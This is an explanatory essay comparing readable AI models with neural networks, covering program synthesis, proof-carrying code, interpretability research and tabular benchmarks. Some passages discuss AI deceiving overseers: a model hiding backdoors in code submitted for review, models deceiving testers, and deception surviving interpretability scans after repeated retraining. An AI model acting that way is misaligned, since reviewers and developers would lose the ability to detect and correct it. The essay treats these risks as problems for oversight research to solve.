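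The separation is harder to achieve than the example suggests. The goal module has to refer to vases, so the builders must find whatever represents a vase among the robot's learned beliefs. False beliefs can also be dangerous. If a robot believed that it lived in a simulation and that breaking simulated vases would save real ones, it might follow its goal perfectly and still break every vase in the house.

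In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) doubts that a short and elegant learning program would be safe merely because people understood it. Wyeth expects such a program to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. It might also pursue something other than its stated goal, just as a language model trained to predict the next word could. Wyeth still thinks a deeper theory of intelligence would probably help, since designers could choose the goal more wisely.

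### Programs in place of weights

The beliefs might be more readable if the system stored them as a probabilistic program, which describes how events come about and how likely each one is. For example, a lender's program might specify that 5% of borrowers lose their jobs, and that 60% of those borrowers miss a payment, as do 10% of the others. Software can then calculate backwards from an event to its likely causes. Out of 1,000 borrowers, 50 lose their jobs and 30 of those miss a payment, as do 95 of the other 950. A borrower who missed a payment therefore has a 30 in 125, or 24%, chance of having lost her job. This calculation applies Bayes's theorem, and a person can understand and dispute every number in it.

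A general AI would need a very large program, and somebody has to write it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon want language models to do this, which is a form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that does a given task. Their proposal in *Constructability* starts with a small program in ordinary code. A language model then submits each new feature or correction as a pull request, the usual way programmers propose changes. Automatic tests and simulations look for errors, and people and other AI systems review each change before accepting it. Segerie and Gédéon expect that reviewers would find backdoors or attempts to gain power more easily in this code than in a neural network.

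The best precedent for building AI from understood parts is the chess program Stockfish, which played better than any human before it used a neural network. Its programmers raised its rating by more than 700 points while keeping the code about the same length. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 700-point advantage should win about 98% of the available points. But the programmers added a neural network in 2020. Chess is also easier to score than most tasks in the wider world, because it has exact rules and a computer can test a change by playing thousands of games.

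Segerie and Gédéon built a prototype that recognises one type of flower in photographs. They trained one small network to detect petals and another to detect the flower's central disk, then combined them to find flower heads. The combined system was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, while an ordinary small network scored 92%. The prototype was much less accurate even though its parts are themselves networks, which makes it far from plain code.

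Segerie and Gédéon estimate that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as they attribute to macOS. No one person could review that much code, so the plan depends on AI reviewers and thorough tests. One commenter mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. An untrustworthy language model might do the same. Segerie and Gédéon assume for now that such deep deception is not a serious problem, a large assumption for a safety plan. They also think a fully autonomous general AI would be too dangerous even if people could read it, and prefer many narrow programs that work together.

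### Code that comes with a proof

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a plan that relies much less on human reviewers. Computers would run a powerful AI's code only if it came with a proof that the code met a stated requirement. For the number program above, the requirement might be that it always stops. The proof is that each repetition uses up one of the 1,000 allowed, so the program must eventually stop.

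An untrusted AI could write both the code and the proof that the code meets its requirement. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check each step against the rules of logic. People would therefore need to trust only the checker, the hardware and the requirement. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help turn the abilities of trained networks into code that a computer can check this way. They would also apply the method to physical devices, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

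A proof applies only to a mathematical description of the world. We might prove that a synthesizer will never make any DNA sequence on a list, but the proof would not help if the list omitted a dangerous sequence or the machine differed from its description. Segerie and Gédéon are wary of formal proofs for this reason. Byrnes similarly objects that nobody can prove what a general AI will do in the real world, because no proof system contains the real world. This objection is strong against a proof that an AI will never do harm, but much weaker against a proof about which sequences a synthesizer will accept.

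### Whether safety requires reading the whole system

Leahy's security argument requires only that the builders prove the property that matters, which they can sometimes do even for a model that nobody could read. A person could not get through a decision tree with a million leaves, but a computer could quickly check every leaf and confirm that none approves a loan above the legal limit.

Properties of neural networks can be proved too. In the two-unit loan network described earlier, the score rises from 0 to 1 as the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum goes from 1 to 2. The score therefore stays between 0 and 1 whenever the sum is between 0 and 2, and proving this doesn't require knowing what the weights mean. Larger networks are harder to check because each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, more than the number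 of atoms in the observable universe. Checking programs can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method is fast for every network. This supports Leahy's advice to choose a way of building AI that keeps the proof manageable.

Sometimes builders can prove something about a small program around the network without analyzing the network itself. If a network recommends insulin doses, a few lines of code can refuse any dose above a fixed maximum. The proof that no higher dose gets through depends only on those lines, so it holds whatever the network recommends. It does not show that the permitted doses are right for the patient.

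Yudkowsky's worry is harder to address with a proof, because nobody has written a mathematical definition of "does not manipulate people". Being able to read the system would help, since a reader might notice a dangerous plan that no requirement had ruled out. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn in their supplement that understanding what an AI is thinking does not automatically let people change it.

A decision tree could serve as one part of a general AI under these proposals, but none of them would build the whole system from trees. They share Rudin's premise that people should choose an understandable design from the start. Rudin can point to small models that match complicated ones on real data, but nobody has built a general AI from understood parts.

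### An argument about ability

Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the Paris engineering school ISEP, objects to neural networks on different grounds. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) examines three families of modern AI and concludes that deep neural networks have too many limitations to lead to general AI. Sublime therefore sees the danger in the flaws and uses of current systems and in the lack of regulation. If Sublime were right about the limitations, networks would never become capable enough to justify Yudkowsky's fears.

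Progress since then has made that position hard to defend. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the model could qualify as general AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios also reported that the model's makers do not know exactly how it thinks.

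## The case for keeping neural networks and explaining them afterwards

Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever build a general AI from parts that people understand. They would keep the large networks that already work and try to find out what those networks compute. The blogger 1a3orn made a detailed case for this in 2023, in reply to Yudkowsky's complaint about giant inscrutable matrices. Other researchers think nobody needs an explanation if the network passes good enough tests.

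### Brains and machines made of simple units

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn infers from animal brains and the history of AI that general intelligence probably has to be "connectionist", meaning made of very many simple units joined together. Every intelligent animal thinks with a huge number of similar, connected cells. Humans became clever partly by growing more of them, although bigger heads made childbirth dangerous. Flying animals cannot carry heavy skulls, and some have packed smaller neurons more tightly instead. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. Then, within a few years, neural networks that a student could put together did better.

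1a3orn does not call this a proof and accepts that a better theory of intelligence could overturn it. The evidence from animals is weaker than the evidence from engineering, because engineers could choose any design and tried the alternatives first. As readers pointed out in the comments, evolution works in small steps and is limited to what living tissue allows. Animals evolved legs, for example, while engineers often do better with wheels. A computer chip also consists of huge numbers of similar transistors, yet it runs programs that people can read.

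### Why matrices may be the easiest networks to inspect

1a3orn concludes that digital neural networks are by far the easiest to understand of all the known ways to produce general intelligence. A digital network calculates in a fixed order, and a researcher can copy it, read every weight, and run it twice on the same sentence with one number changed. Connectionist systems that do not use matrices can be harder to study. Brain cells fire at irregular times, so a researcher has to work out when each signal matters as well as what it means. A device that stored its weights in physical components might be even harder to study, because just reading the weights could be a huge job.

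That may be true, but the essay compares matrices only with designs that are harder to inspect. One reader, who had studied the brain for years, suggested building several large networks joined by a few fixed, narrow channels, so that people could watch what passed between them. 1a3orn liked the idea and agreed that training a system's beliefs and its goals separately would probably make both easier to interpret. But 1a3orn expected limits, because cleverer animals seem to have more general-purpose brain tissue. The reader disagreed, replying that most of the brain's long-range wiring is fixed before birth.

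### Whether the world or the network is to blame

1a3orn thinks neural networks are hard to read mainly because the world is complicated. If so, switching to another kind of model will not help much. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent everything people write about, including things that never happened or could not happen. Researchers have completely decoded some small networks, so matrices are not unreadable in themselves.

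From this, 1a3orn predicts "with high confidence" that any model as good as GPT-4 at predicting text will be hard to interpret at first. This prediction is much less secure than the claims about brains and engineering. To test it, someone would have to build an equally good model of a very different kind and try to read it.

An interpretability researcher objected in the comments that networks also add difficulties. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by using overlapping combinations of units, which researchers call superposition. One unit might then respond both to legal language and to pictures of boats, even though the two are unrelated. 1a3orn conceded that the essay had made interpretation sound too easy. Some difficulty is unavoidable because the world is complex, but training can add a lot to it.

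Another reader imagined a chatbot that programmers wrote entirely by hand, with "penguins live in Antarctica" in a long list of facts. Changing "Antarctica" to "Canada" would put penguins in the chatbot's poems about Canada. Nobody could read the whole program, but people could look things up in it. But the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that readable labels can make a system seem better understood than it is.

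1a3orn ends with the example of an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions and calls the movements inscrutable. Johannes Kepler later used those tables to discover simple laws, so the movements had seemed inscrutable only because people didn't yet know the laws. A reader replied that engineers choose how to build AI, whereas nobody chooses how planets move. The comparison supports further study of neural networks without justifying the decision to build them.

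### If people can translate a network, why not write the translation?

One reader thought 1a3orn's position undermined itself. People who try to explain networks assume that a more abstract description of the same computation exists. If they succeed, they will have turned the network into something like the rule-based AI of earlier decades. One could then reasonably wish that engineers had written that version directly instead of training a network and decoding it.

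1a3orn replied that people may be able to translate a finished network without having any way to find the translation on their own. For example, any network whose units turn negative sums into zero is exactly equivalent to some decision tree. The two-unit loan network described earlier becomes this tree:

```
job + address above 0?
  no:  score is 0
  yes: job + address above 1?
         no:  score is job + address
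         yes: score is 2 − (job + address)
```

Although the tree's questions test a sum instead of a single column, and two of its leaves hold formulas, a person can easily follow it. But each extra unit in the network can double the number of leaves, so the tree for a large network could be astronomically big. 1a3orn expects that on many tasks, a program searching directly for a tree would still be running when "the continents collide and the sun cools".

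The reader answered that this tree is the wrong translation, because a good explanation would recover the procedure the network actually uses, which could be far shorter. Gradient descent found that procedure in a single training run without understanding anything, so designers with a good theory should need fewer steps. Another commenter cited the success of handwritten chess programs and thought that building AI by hand would be slower, but not astronomically slower. This commenter still expected networks to win wherever people were free to use both.

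1a3orn has the stronger argument here. The reader is right that a giant tree is a poor example of an explanation, but a training run shows only that adjusting weights can find the procedure. A small change to a weight usually changes the error slightly, which tells gradient descent which way to go, whereas a small change to a line of code often breaks the program and gives no such guidance. A greedy program fails to find even the tree for borrowers who changed job or address, and an exhaustive search finds it only because the table is small. A theory of language and reasoning might make the search unnecessary, but nobody has one that is good enough.

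The objection does give people a reason to finish the translation. Once a network has found a useful procedure, they could extract it and run the readable version instead of the network.

### Seventy years of general methods

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) similarly argues from the history of AI that general methods able to use more computing power win in the long run, by a large margin. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features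 chosen by people.

Sutton argues that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. A learning program can use the extra power, but a handwritten rule doesn't improve with it. Built-in knowledge therefore helps at first, but progress levels off and the knowledge can even hinder further progress. Sutton also thinks the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so designers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

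This argument is about performance, and it counts against handwritten knowledge more than against readable models. Search is one of Sutton's two general methods, and Deep Blue used it to beat Kasparov, though its engineers could have explained every number in the machine. Programs that look for the best small tree also use computing power to find better models. More computing power cannot supply information that is missing from a hospital's records, so Sutton's history has little bearing on the noisy problems that interest Rudin. It is a more serious warning for anyone who wants to write out a general AI's concepts one at a time.

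### Amodei's race to understand trained models

Even if general AI has to be a neural network, people might not learn to understand it in time. This is the main point of *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He treats progress in AI as impossible to stop, but argues that people can still influence the order in which things happen. He wants researchers to understand models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful.

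The goal is a test that works like an MRI scan. Researchers would examine a model's internal workings for a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and for weaknesses that let users get around its safety rules. Developers would use further training to treat any problems, then scan the model again. In an early exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and asked other teams to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some using tools for looking inside the model.

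Amodei expects other benefits from explaining networks too. The law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that work. In biology, models predict features of DNA and proteins well but give researchers little insight into why.

Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but that a full "MRI" of very advanced models would take five to ten years. On this timetable, powerful AI could easily arrive before the tools to understand it. Amodei therefore asked other companies to spend more on interpretability and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two and let them use some of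 that time to understand their models.

A scan that found most problems would help, but it would not make a model safe. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden tendency to deceive, and the scan catches 80 of them without flagging any of the others. Of the 920 that pass, 20 are deceptive, so the risk that a model in use is deceptive falls from 10% to about 2%. But if developers keep retraining the models that fail until they pass, some of those models may still deceive in ways the scan cannot detect, and the risk would then be higher than 2%.

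The most capable AI systems of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, are still large neural networks, as 1a3orn and Sutton would have expected. It is now very hard to argue that networks will stall and leave room for something more readable. Developers have put far more money and computing power into networks than into any alternative, so the success of networks does not prove that no other design could work. But it makes Amodei's race more urgent, because AI systems became this capable near the early end of the forecast and researchers' understanding of them has not kept up.

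### Whether testing is enough

People rely on many things they cannot explain, and some researchers would rely on neural networks in the same way. The machine-learning conference NIPS held a debate on the subject in 2017, which its programme lists as *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argued that machine learning does not need interpretability, against Caruana and Simard, both of Microsoft, who argued that it does.

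LeCun compared AI with medicine. Doctors used aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers test new drugs in stages and stop a trial if too many patients die. Ali Rahimi, another speaker at the conference, had compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers lacked theories of why their methods worked. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

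Caruana answered with the example of a 1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were in most danger. A rule-based system learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records, but only because the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did very well. Nautilus quotes Caruana and colleagues' conclusion that the project's neural networks must have learned the same thing, although nobody could see it in them. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) warned that such models can be dangerous in medicine despite their high accuracy.

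Suppose 4% of the asthma patients died with intensive care, and 20% would have died without it. A model that predicted a 4% risk would pass any test on the hospital's past records. If the hospital used the model to decide who could go home, five times as many of these patients would die.

This is a strong argument against relying on tests with old records. LeCun's staged trials would do better because they measure what happens when people act on the model's advice, but some patients might die before the trial stopped. A doctor who read the rule could object before anyone was hurt. Researchers could also find the problem without a readable model by giving a network the same patient's record twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the predictions, but only if they thought to check asthma.

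Later critics of post-hoc explanation have also asked for trials. *The AI/ML Wars* (Mayo, 2022) quotes Babic and colleagues, who call such explanations "fool's gold" because they may not give the real reasons for a prediction. Babic and colleagues want regulators to look at how a system performs when its intended users work with it. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing in as many different populations as possible.

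Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, supports trials where they are feasible, and points out that even a model that is not a black box can lack proper validation. Researchers at Duke University developed a model for choosing breast cancer chemotherapy, and doctors used it before anyone had validated it. The researchers had left out data that did not fit. Mayo suggests using explanation methods to look for a model's faults and help people challenge its decisions, rather than to win their trust.

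A trial also covers only the version tested. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, training can be highly sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order of the examples. Unlike aspirin, which stays the same from year to year, a network may need testing again after a hospital retrains it.

The main problem with testing general AI is that the model might deceive the testers. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

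### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on training networks, argued for accuracy on Twitter in February 2020. He asked whether people with cancer would want an AI surgeon to be illegal if it cured 90% of patients but could not explain how it worked, while a human surgeon cured 80%. A ban would mean 100 fewer cures per 1,000 patients. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton has argued that people cannot explain how they recognise a handwritten number either.

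The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking who was in the 10% that the AI failed to cure. If its training data came mostly from white men, it might do worse for women and Black patients. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* develops this reply, and an invented example shows how much it can matter:

| | Cured in group A (800 patients) | Cured in group B (200 patients) | Total cured |
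|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 |
| Human surgeon | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 800 |
| Better surgeon for each group | 760 | 160 | 920 |

The AI is better on average, but patients in group B should choose the human. Hospitals can discover this by counting cures in each group, without knowing how the AI works. Crawford's objection is therefore mainly a reason to test in more detail. An explanation would be most useful for groups that are too small to measure or that nobody thought to check.

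Mayo questions where the success rates come from, since the human surgeon may get the hardest cases. Suppose both surgeons cure 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. The AI cures 90% overall if it gets five easy cases for every hard one, while the human, who is just as good, cures 80% if she gets equal numbers of each. A trial that assigned patients at random would avoid this mistake. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) recounts a more practical worry from the data scientist Vicki Boykis, who joked that the real choice might be between an AI surgeon running on outdated software and one running on a spreadsheet.

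Many medical AI systems only advise a doctor, who can ignore them. The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability against the complaint that it costs accuracy. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) includes the argument that preferring a more accurate black box could itself be "a form of lethal prejudice", because patients might do better with the less accurate system. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time by themselves. They follow a black box that is right 90% of the time in half of their cases, and a readable model that is right 85% of the time in nine cases out of ten. If they choose those cases without regard to who is right, the results are:

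- With the black box: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%
- With the readable model: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 70% = 83.5%

If doctors followed both systems equally often, the black box would do better. Only a trial with real doctors can show how often they would follow each one.

Hinton's question also leaves out the possibility of an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients and that people can understand. If engineers could build one, patients would not have to choose between a high cure rate and an explanation.

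## Does a readable model lose accuracy?

Patients would not face Hinton's choice if a readable system could be as accurate as an opaque one. Many researchers assume it cannot. The US defence research agency DARPA illustrated this assumption with a chart in which models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. Researchers have since compared readable and opaque models on many data sets. On some, the readable model is almost as accurate, while on others its error is nearly twice as large.

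### The FICO competition

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, ran a public competition to predict who would fail to repay a loan, using the records of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes. The organisers assumed that the task required a black box, so they asked entrants to build one and then explain it.

Rudin and colleagues submitted a readable model instead. It grouped related columns, such as those about late payments, calculated a risk score for each group, and combined these into a final score. A loan officer could see which group had counted most against an applicant, then look inside that group for the reason. The model was about as accurate as the black boxes, and FICO gave the team a special award. Rudin's group has also matched black boxes on this data with scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points and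 fit on a single slide.

A later test by other researchers supports the result. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 real tables, including FICO's. It scored predictions of yes-or-no outcomes by AUC, which for FICO's data is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On FICO's data the best model scored 0.801, a readable additive model 0.799, a random forest 0.793, and even a plain weighted sum of the columns 0.786. Out of 1,000 pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, the best model would put only about two more in the right order than the readable additive model.

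### Predicting arrests with three rules

The three-input model that Rudin compares with COMPAS came from a program called CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. It searches for the best-scoring list of rules much as GOSDT searches for the best-scoring tree. On records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find this list and prove that no other list scored better:

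```
if male and aged 18 to 20:                            predict arrest
else if aged 21 to 23, with 2 or 3 earlier offences:  predict arrest
else if more than 3 earlier offences:                 predict arrest
else:                                                 predict no arrest
```

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false alarms on the Broward data, so their overall accuracy must be similar too. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS was about 65% accurate on the same county's records. They found that a weighted sum of two inputs, age and number of earlier convictions, was right 67% of the time, while a more flexible model with seven inputs was right 65% of the time.

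COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine-learning method, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best learned model. The flexible model is a better comparison, and Rudin adds that readable and opaque learning methods do about equally well on many definitions of reoffending. But all these models are wrong for about one person in three, and always predicting "no arrest" would have been right for about 55% of the Broward defendants. The readable list loses little accuracy here because no known model predicts arrests well.

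### One tree against the best model

Two famous cases cannot settle the general question, and people often misread the wider evidence because they mix up three comparisons. The first compares a single small tree with the best model of any kind. The second compares readable additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each column, with the best model of any kind. The third, which is the most publicised, compares tree ensembles with neural networks, neither of which is readable.

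Single decision trees usually score lower than models people can't read. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven data sets for a single tree, a random forest, boosted trees and an ordinary neural network. It uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The tree scored below the best opaque model on all seven data sets, by 0.016 to 0.190 with a median of 0.042, though it beat the random forest on two. A single tree can still be too large to read, and one small enough to read might score even lower.

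Programs that search more thoroughly than CART build better trees. *Learning a Decision Tree Algorithm with Transformers* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of building a tree on 91 data sets. With two levels of questions, GOSDT, one of these more thorough programs, had an average rank of 2.68 and CART 3.30, where 1 is best. GOSDT ran out of memory on deeper trees, a limit that newer programs such as PRAXIS have eased. The test compared trees only with other trees, so it does not measure how much a better search would narrow the gap between trees and the best opaque model.

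How much accuracy a tree loses also depends on whether it predicts a category or a number. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested readable methods on 216 data sets and limited ordinary trees to six levels, or at most 64 leaves. On the 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, most of the methods were almost equally accurate. On the 137 with numeric outcomes, trees were clearly less accurate than additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula.

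Decision trees have trouble fitting a slope because each leaf stores a single number, so the tree has to approximate the slope in steps. Suppose a house's value rises steadily from 0 to 100 as its floor area grows. To stay within 1 of the right value everywhere, each leaf can cover a range of only 2, so the tree needs 50 leaves for floor area alone, while a formula needs one multiplication.

### Additive models against the best model

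An additive model has the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + a constant,

where each function can be any curve and uses only one column. A lender could print the curves and work out a decision by hand. Suppose the constant is −2.0, and an applicant's missed payments add 1.5, her debts add 0.8 and her income subtracts 0.5. The total is −0.2. The standard formula for turning such a total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^0.2), gives a 45% risk of default.

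The leading version is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM. Like XGBoost, it is built from boosted trees, but each of its small trees uses only one column. However many trees use income, they add up to one income curve. In an ordinary ensemble, each tree mixes several columns, so the trees don't add up to one curve per column.

The restriction can reduce accuracy. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) points out that additive models can struggle when columns matter in combination. In the example of borrowers who changed job or address, suppose a new job alone adds 3 points of risk and a new address alone adds 3. A purely additive model then has to give 6 points to people who changed both, even though they repay. EBMs can include terms for pairs of columns, which solves this case but not combinations of three or more.

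TabArena's results make it possible to see how often this matters. On 19 of its data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the tuned EBM trailed the best score from any method by these amounts:

| Gap in AUC | Data sets | What they predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 or less | 5 | default on FICO's loans, credit card default, diabetes, response to a bank's marketing, Android malware |
| 0.006 to 0.010 | 4 | online purchases, customers leaving, airline satisfaction, whether chemicals biodegrade |
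| 0.011 to 0.020 | 8 | including company bankruptcy, blood donation and German credit risk |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 2 | software defects, whether drivers accept a coupon |

The median gap is 0.013, or 13 more pairs in the wrong order out of every 1,000. Part of that is luck, because picking the best of dozens of scores on each data set favours whichever model happened to do well. The EBM trailed by 0.013 on the blood donation data, but its own score typically varied by about 0.03 between splits of the data. The largest gap, on the coupon data, can't be luck of this kind. Rudin and others had used that data in a 2017 paper on readable rule sets. Such rules can combine several columns, so an additive model's failure does not rule out every readable model.

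The EBM lost more accuracy when predicting numbers. Across ten such data sets, its typical error was a median of about 16% larger than the best model's. The two errors were almost equal for insurance costs, but the EBM's was 1.8 times as large for the noise made by sections of aircraft wing.

Rankings can make the loss of accuracy look bigger than it is. TabArena rates models with Elo points, the system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. The best setting of the EBM, a model whose curves people can inspect, had 1,292 points, and the best setting of LightGBM, a form of boosted trees, had 1,532. By the Elo formula, the boosted trees should win about 80% of the time, but a win by 0.002 counts as much as a win by 0.04. The EBM also beats random forests on average, although Breiman had given forests an A+ for prediction. The best forest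 setting had 1,201 points.

Two newer studies found modest losses in accuracy and reached different conclusions. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The researchers also turned post-hoc explanations of the black box back into predictors, and the best of these scored 0.895. They conclude that their results count somewhat against Rudin's advice, because a user could keep the more accurate black box and still learn nearly as much from its explanations. This applies to what the explanations convey about the outcome in general, but an applicant who wants to know why the model refused her still needs an explanation that is faithful in her own case.

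In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a readable system for decisions about donated kidneys was 0.014 less accurate than XGBoost. One difficult group made up 14.2% of the test cases but accounted for about two-thirds of the extra cost of the readable system's mistakes. On average, a case in that group added about twelve times as much cost as a case outside it. If a hospital can recognise such cases in advance, it could send them to a specialist and use the readable system for the rest.

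All these comparisons use fixed datasets, so they leave out any gain from correcting mistakes that a readable model exposes, as happened in Rudin's work on the power grid.

### Tree ensembles against neural networks

For years, researchers reported that trees beat deep learning on tabular data, but they meant ensembles of trees, not single trees. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) extensively tuned both kinds of model and found that ensembles stayed ahead on medium-sized tables. They then altered the data to find out why, and identified three causes.

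- **Jagged patterns.** Risk may jump at a threshold, such as a borrower's first missed payment. When the researchers smoothed out such jumps in the training data, the ensembles got worse and the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the networks had not been learning the jumps.
- **Useless columns.** Tables often contain columns that have nothing to do with the outcome. Removing them narrowed the gap, and adding more widened it. A tree can simply never use a column, while a network has to learn to give it almost no weight.
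- **Mixed columns.** The researchers replaced the columns with weighted mixtures of all of them, a change known as a rotation. This loses no information, but the networks then came out ahead.

If a lender replaced "income" and "debts" with two columns that each blend both, a tree that had needed one question about debts would need many questions about the blends to approximate the same cutoff. An ordinary network can undo the blending in its first layer, which already calculates weighted sums of its inputs. Trees had been outperforming networks partly because people had already put the useful facts into separate columns.

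The evidence for the old result was weaker than it seemed, because only 12 of the 47 data sets in that benchmark met the standards that Erickson and colleagues later set for TabArena. In 2025 they found that the best ordinary networks matched boosted trees when researchers tuned many versions of each model and combined them. On small data sets, a new kind of network called TabPFN beat both.

TabPFN's developers train it to fill in hidden answers in huge numbers of artificial tables. A user then gives it a real table and new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without any change to its weights. The first version handled 1,000 rows. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September 2026 version handles a million rows and has 220 million parameters. It has 1,866 Elo points on TabArena, while the best tree ensemble has 1,404, so it should win about 93% of their comparisons.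 Preparing it takes about 2 seconds per 1,000 rows, while tuning the tree ensemble takes about 7 minutes.

TabPFN also beat boosted trees in other tests. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the previous version, TabPFN-3, beat the boosted-tree program CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 data sets. The newest TabPFN still trails ordinary neural networks on very large tables and on tables where the new cases come from a later period or a different group, such as another hospital. Ordinary neural networks do best on these tables, so tree ensembles no longer lead there either.

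These results don't bear directly on readable models. A winning ensemble could be as hard to read as the model that uses 13,000 questions to sort dry beans. The ensembles' wins and their later defeat are therefore little evidence of how accurate a tree with ten leaves can be.

Better networks raise the standard that readable models have to meet. In TabArena's 2025 results, the best method on each table had on average 8.3% less error than the tuned LightGBM ensemble. By September 2026 this gap had grown to 16.4%, although LightGBM had not changed. The gap for the EBM was already 14.4% in 2025 and has probably grown too, though it should have grown least where outcomes are noisy.

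### Prototype networks for images

The bird-recognising networks that Rudin's colleagues built are called prototype networks, after the parts of training photographs that they use for comparison. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) describe in *This Looks Like That*, works in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
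2. The program compares every patch with every stored prototype, ten for each species. During training, the researchers replace each prototype with the closest patch from a real photograph of that species, so that people can look at it.
3. For each prototype, the program keeps only the similarity score of the best-matching patch.
4. Each species' total is a weighted sum of these scores.

If a bird's head scores 4.0 against a sparrow prototype with a weight of 1.2, and its throat scores 2.5 against another with a weight of 1.0, together they add 4.8 + 2.5 = 7.3 to that sparrow's total. The user sees both pairs of patches and the sum.

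The researchers tested this on cropped photographs of 200 bird species, using six standard image networks with and without prototypes. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.9 percentage points (75.1% to 78.0%) to a loss of 3.5 points (81.5% to 78.0%). Even the largest loss is small for a task on which no readable tree comes close. But people can inspect only the last steps of the network's computation. The network matches patches by comparing lists of unnamed numbers, and its measure of similarity may differ from a person's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that compressing the photographs, which people barely notice, could change which patches the network matched.

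Rudin's group has had a similar result in medicine. They studied a widely used black box that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms years in advance, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They used this finding to design a more readable model, replacing some of the black box's opaque parts with an explicit comparison of the two sides. The new model was much simpler and did nearly as well, and doctors could see where the two breasts differed.

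### When readability is cheap

Rudin's claim that accuracy and readability need not conflict was always mainly about data whose columns already mean something. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* makes the same distinction between tables and images or language. The rotation experiment is good evidence for this distinction, because the trees lost their advantage when the researchers removed only the meaning of the columns and kept all the information in the tables. A photograph has no meaningful columns, so a network has to turn the pixels into something like a head or a throat before a readable calculation can start.

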